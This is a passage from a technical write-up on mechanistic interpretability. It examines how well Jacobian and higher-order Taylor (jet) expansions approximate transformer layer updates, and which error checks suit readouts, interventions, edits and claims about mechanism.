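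The relative error for the whole output equals the relative error for the update multiplied by ‖Δg‖ / ‖Δh + Δg‖, where Δh is the change to the input and Δg is the change in the update. If the update barely changes, this factor is tiny, and the layer looks almost linear even when the Jacobian predicts the update poorly. One remedy is to subtract Δh from both the true and the predicted change in the output before calculating the error. Another is to also report the error of a map that only copies its input, which shows how much the Jacobian improves on copying.

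The copy should count when predicting what a later state will contain, but it is irrelevant to the claim that a layer turns one concept into another approximately linearly. The copy is a problem only when the input and output are at the same position. A linear relational embedding for "Miles Davis plays the" goes from the musician's name to a later token, so the residual stream does not carry the musician's state there directly. Li's error measurements use the same position for input and output and include the copy, so some of the apparent linearity of those layers comes from it.

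A small error in the hidden state can also greatly affect the output. To test this, Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, took each hidden state, found the 64 most similar states, fitted a linear map to what the layer did to them, and replaced the true next state with the map's prediction. These maps are fitted rather than computed from derivatives. Each uses only one position at a time, so it has no direct access to information that attention brings in from other positions.

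The model's next-token probabilities tended to change more when the map's relative error was larger. The rank correlation averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models and reached 0.95 in some cases, but was only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters most for the output is concentrated in the part the simple map misses.

The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Any replacement further from the true state will tend to disturb the output more, so one would need to compare the missed part with random errors of the same length. The maps also had a rank of at most 64, far below the hidden state's dimension, so they couldn't copy the whole input. Some of what they missed may simply be input they didn't pass on.

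Yoo's other results give a clearer reason to check the output as well as the hidden state. Among the transitions that the linear maps fitted worst, the correlation between the size of the error and the change in the output fell to 0.06. Small neural networks fitted in place of the linear maps had almost the same average error (0.43, compared with 0.41 for the linear maps) but changed the output only about half as much.

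### What higher-order expansions add

The Jacobian gives the first-order term of a Taylor series. The second-order term uses second derivatives to capture curvature and interactions between pairs of inputs, so it can account for an attention weight and the vector it multiplies changing at once. Higher-order terms improve the approximation only for some functions. The table shows relative errors for expansions around x = 0.

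| Highest order | eˣ, from 0 to 1 | log(1 + x), from 0 to 2 | Threshold neuron, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 2.21 | 1 |

For eˣ, each extra order makes the prediction much better. For log(1 + x), a step of 2 is too long for the series to converge, so extra orders make the prediction worse. For the threshold neuron, extra orders change nothing because all its higher derivatives at 0 are zero.

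In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use jets, which are Taylor series cut off at a chosen order, to rewrite a transformer as a sum of separate paths from input to output, plus a remainder. Their expansions can combine jets taken at several points, with weights that can be chosen to fit the model's output. They note that the remainder generally doesn't vanish at higher orders, and that they aim to make the computation easier to interpret, not to minimize error.

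In this framework, the logit lens is a zeroth-order expansion, because it leaves out the difference between the middle-layer state and the final one. The first-order version adds the slope times that difference, and its scores are closer to the model's own in the GPT models tested. But it calculates that difference using the model's actual final state, so it approximates only the normalization, not the effect of the later layers.

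They also prove that a residual network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU has an exact first-order expansion if one can choose the weights separately for each input. For the threshold neuron, this would mean using the tangent at 0 when x is below 0.4 and the tangent at 1 when it is above. Choosing correctly requires knowing which side of the threshold the input is on. Recomputing which neurons or latents are active can provide this information, but adding higher-order terms can't.

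Higher-order approximations also lack much of the Jacobian's convenience. The full set of second derivatives between two 4,096-dimensional states has about 69 billion entries. One can compute the second-order effect of a single change without storing them all, but this doesn't give a matrix to invert or split into singular vectors.

### Matching the check to the question

Relative error matters little for a readout. The average Jacobian on Qwen3.6-27B predicted the final state badly but still revealed "Italy". A readout should be judged by whether it finds the right concept on new inputs, which faithfulness measures for a single relation. Its score should be clearly higher than that of a map that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same answer.

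For a small intervention, the appropriate test is the sweep over step sizes, up to the largest step one intends to use. If the aim is only to choose a layer, the linearization just needs to rank the layers correctly, as in Nettasinghe and Joseph's experiment. If the size of the effect matters, one needs to measure the relative error in the quantity one wants to change, such as the score for a particular word.

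A large edit computed from the Jacobian only has to work when one runs the model. The causality score tests this directly, and one should also check that unrelated facts stay the same. An edit can succeed even if the slope isn't accurate over the whole distance, as the overshooting edit in the tanh example showed.

Claims about mechanism need the strictest test. To say that a layer linearly turns one concept into another, one should show a low relative error at t = 1, measured along the real difference between the concepts, in both directions, and with the residual copy removed. If the claim concerns SAE latents, the prediction also has to include the latents that switch on or off. A control with random weights can show whether the linearity comes from training.
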